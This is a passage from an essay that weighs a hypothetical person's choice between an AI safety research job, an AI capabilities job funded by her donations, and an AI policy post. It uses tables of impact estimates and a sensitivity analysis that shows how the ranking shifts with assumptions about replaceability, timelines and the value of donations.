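| Harm from speeding up AI | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Share that would happen anyway | 60% | 70% | n/a |
| Harm she adds | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Good done by donations | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Chance of being ready in time | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The policy post comes first, but this ranking is unreliable because other assumptions that are about as plausible put each of the other jobs first. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

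| Changed assumption | Safety | Capabilities and donations | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| The median is two years | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| The policy group already has lawmakers' trust | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 70% of the policy work would happen anyway | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 90% of the capabilities harm would happen anyway | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Donations do twice as much good | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
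| Donations do a third as much good | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| The safety researcher also gives $200,000 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The choice between the safety role and the policy post depends on timing and replaceability. The new group is a better choice than the safety role only if the median is longer than about 3.3 years. A post at an existing group is better whatever the median, as long as the runner-up would have done less than about two-thirds as much as she would. She can learn a good deal about the runner-up by asking the group whom it would hire instead.

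The capabilities role ranks first if at least 85% of the harm she does there would happen anyway because the company would hire someone else, or if donations do at least 30% more good than the table assumes. Both are possible. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an Open Philanthropy post, says the organization can usually point outside donors to gifts that are two to five times as cost-effective as its main donor's next grant. But Open Philanthropy was recruiting donors when it wrote that, and outside money will be less scarce if even part of the expected wave of donations arrives. If that wave cuts the value of her donations to a third, the job does slightly more harm than good. For companies that are short of talent, 85% also looks too high.

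Even if she is right about the donations, she could do better as a safety researcher. Safety researchers at the same companies also earn enough to give, and one who gives $200,000 scores 3.6, three times as much as the capabilities engineer who gives the same. So the donations justify a capabilities job only for someone who can't get a safety job with similar pay and wouldn't do well in policy. Fewer people meet that last condition than used to. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* counts hundreds of jobs that could help, many of which are not technical.
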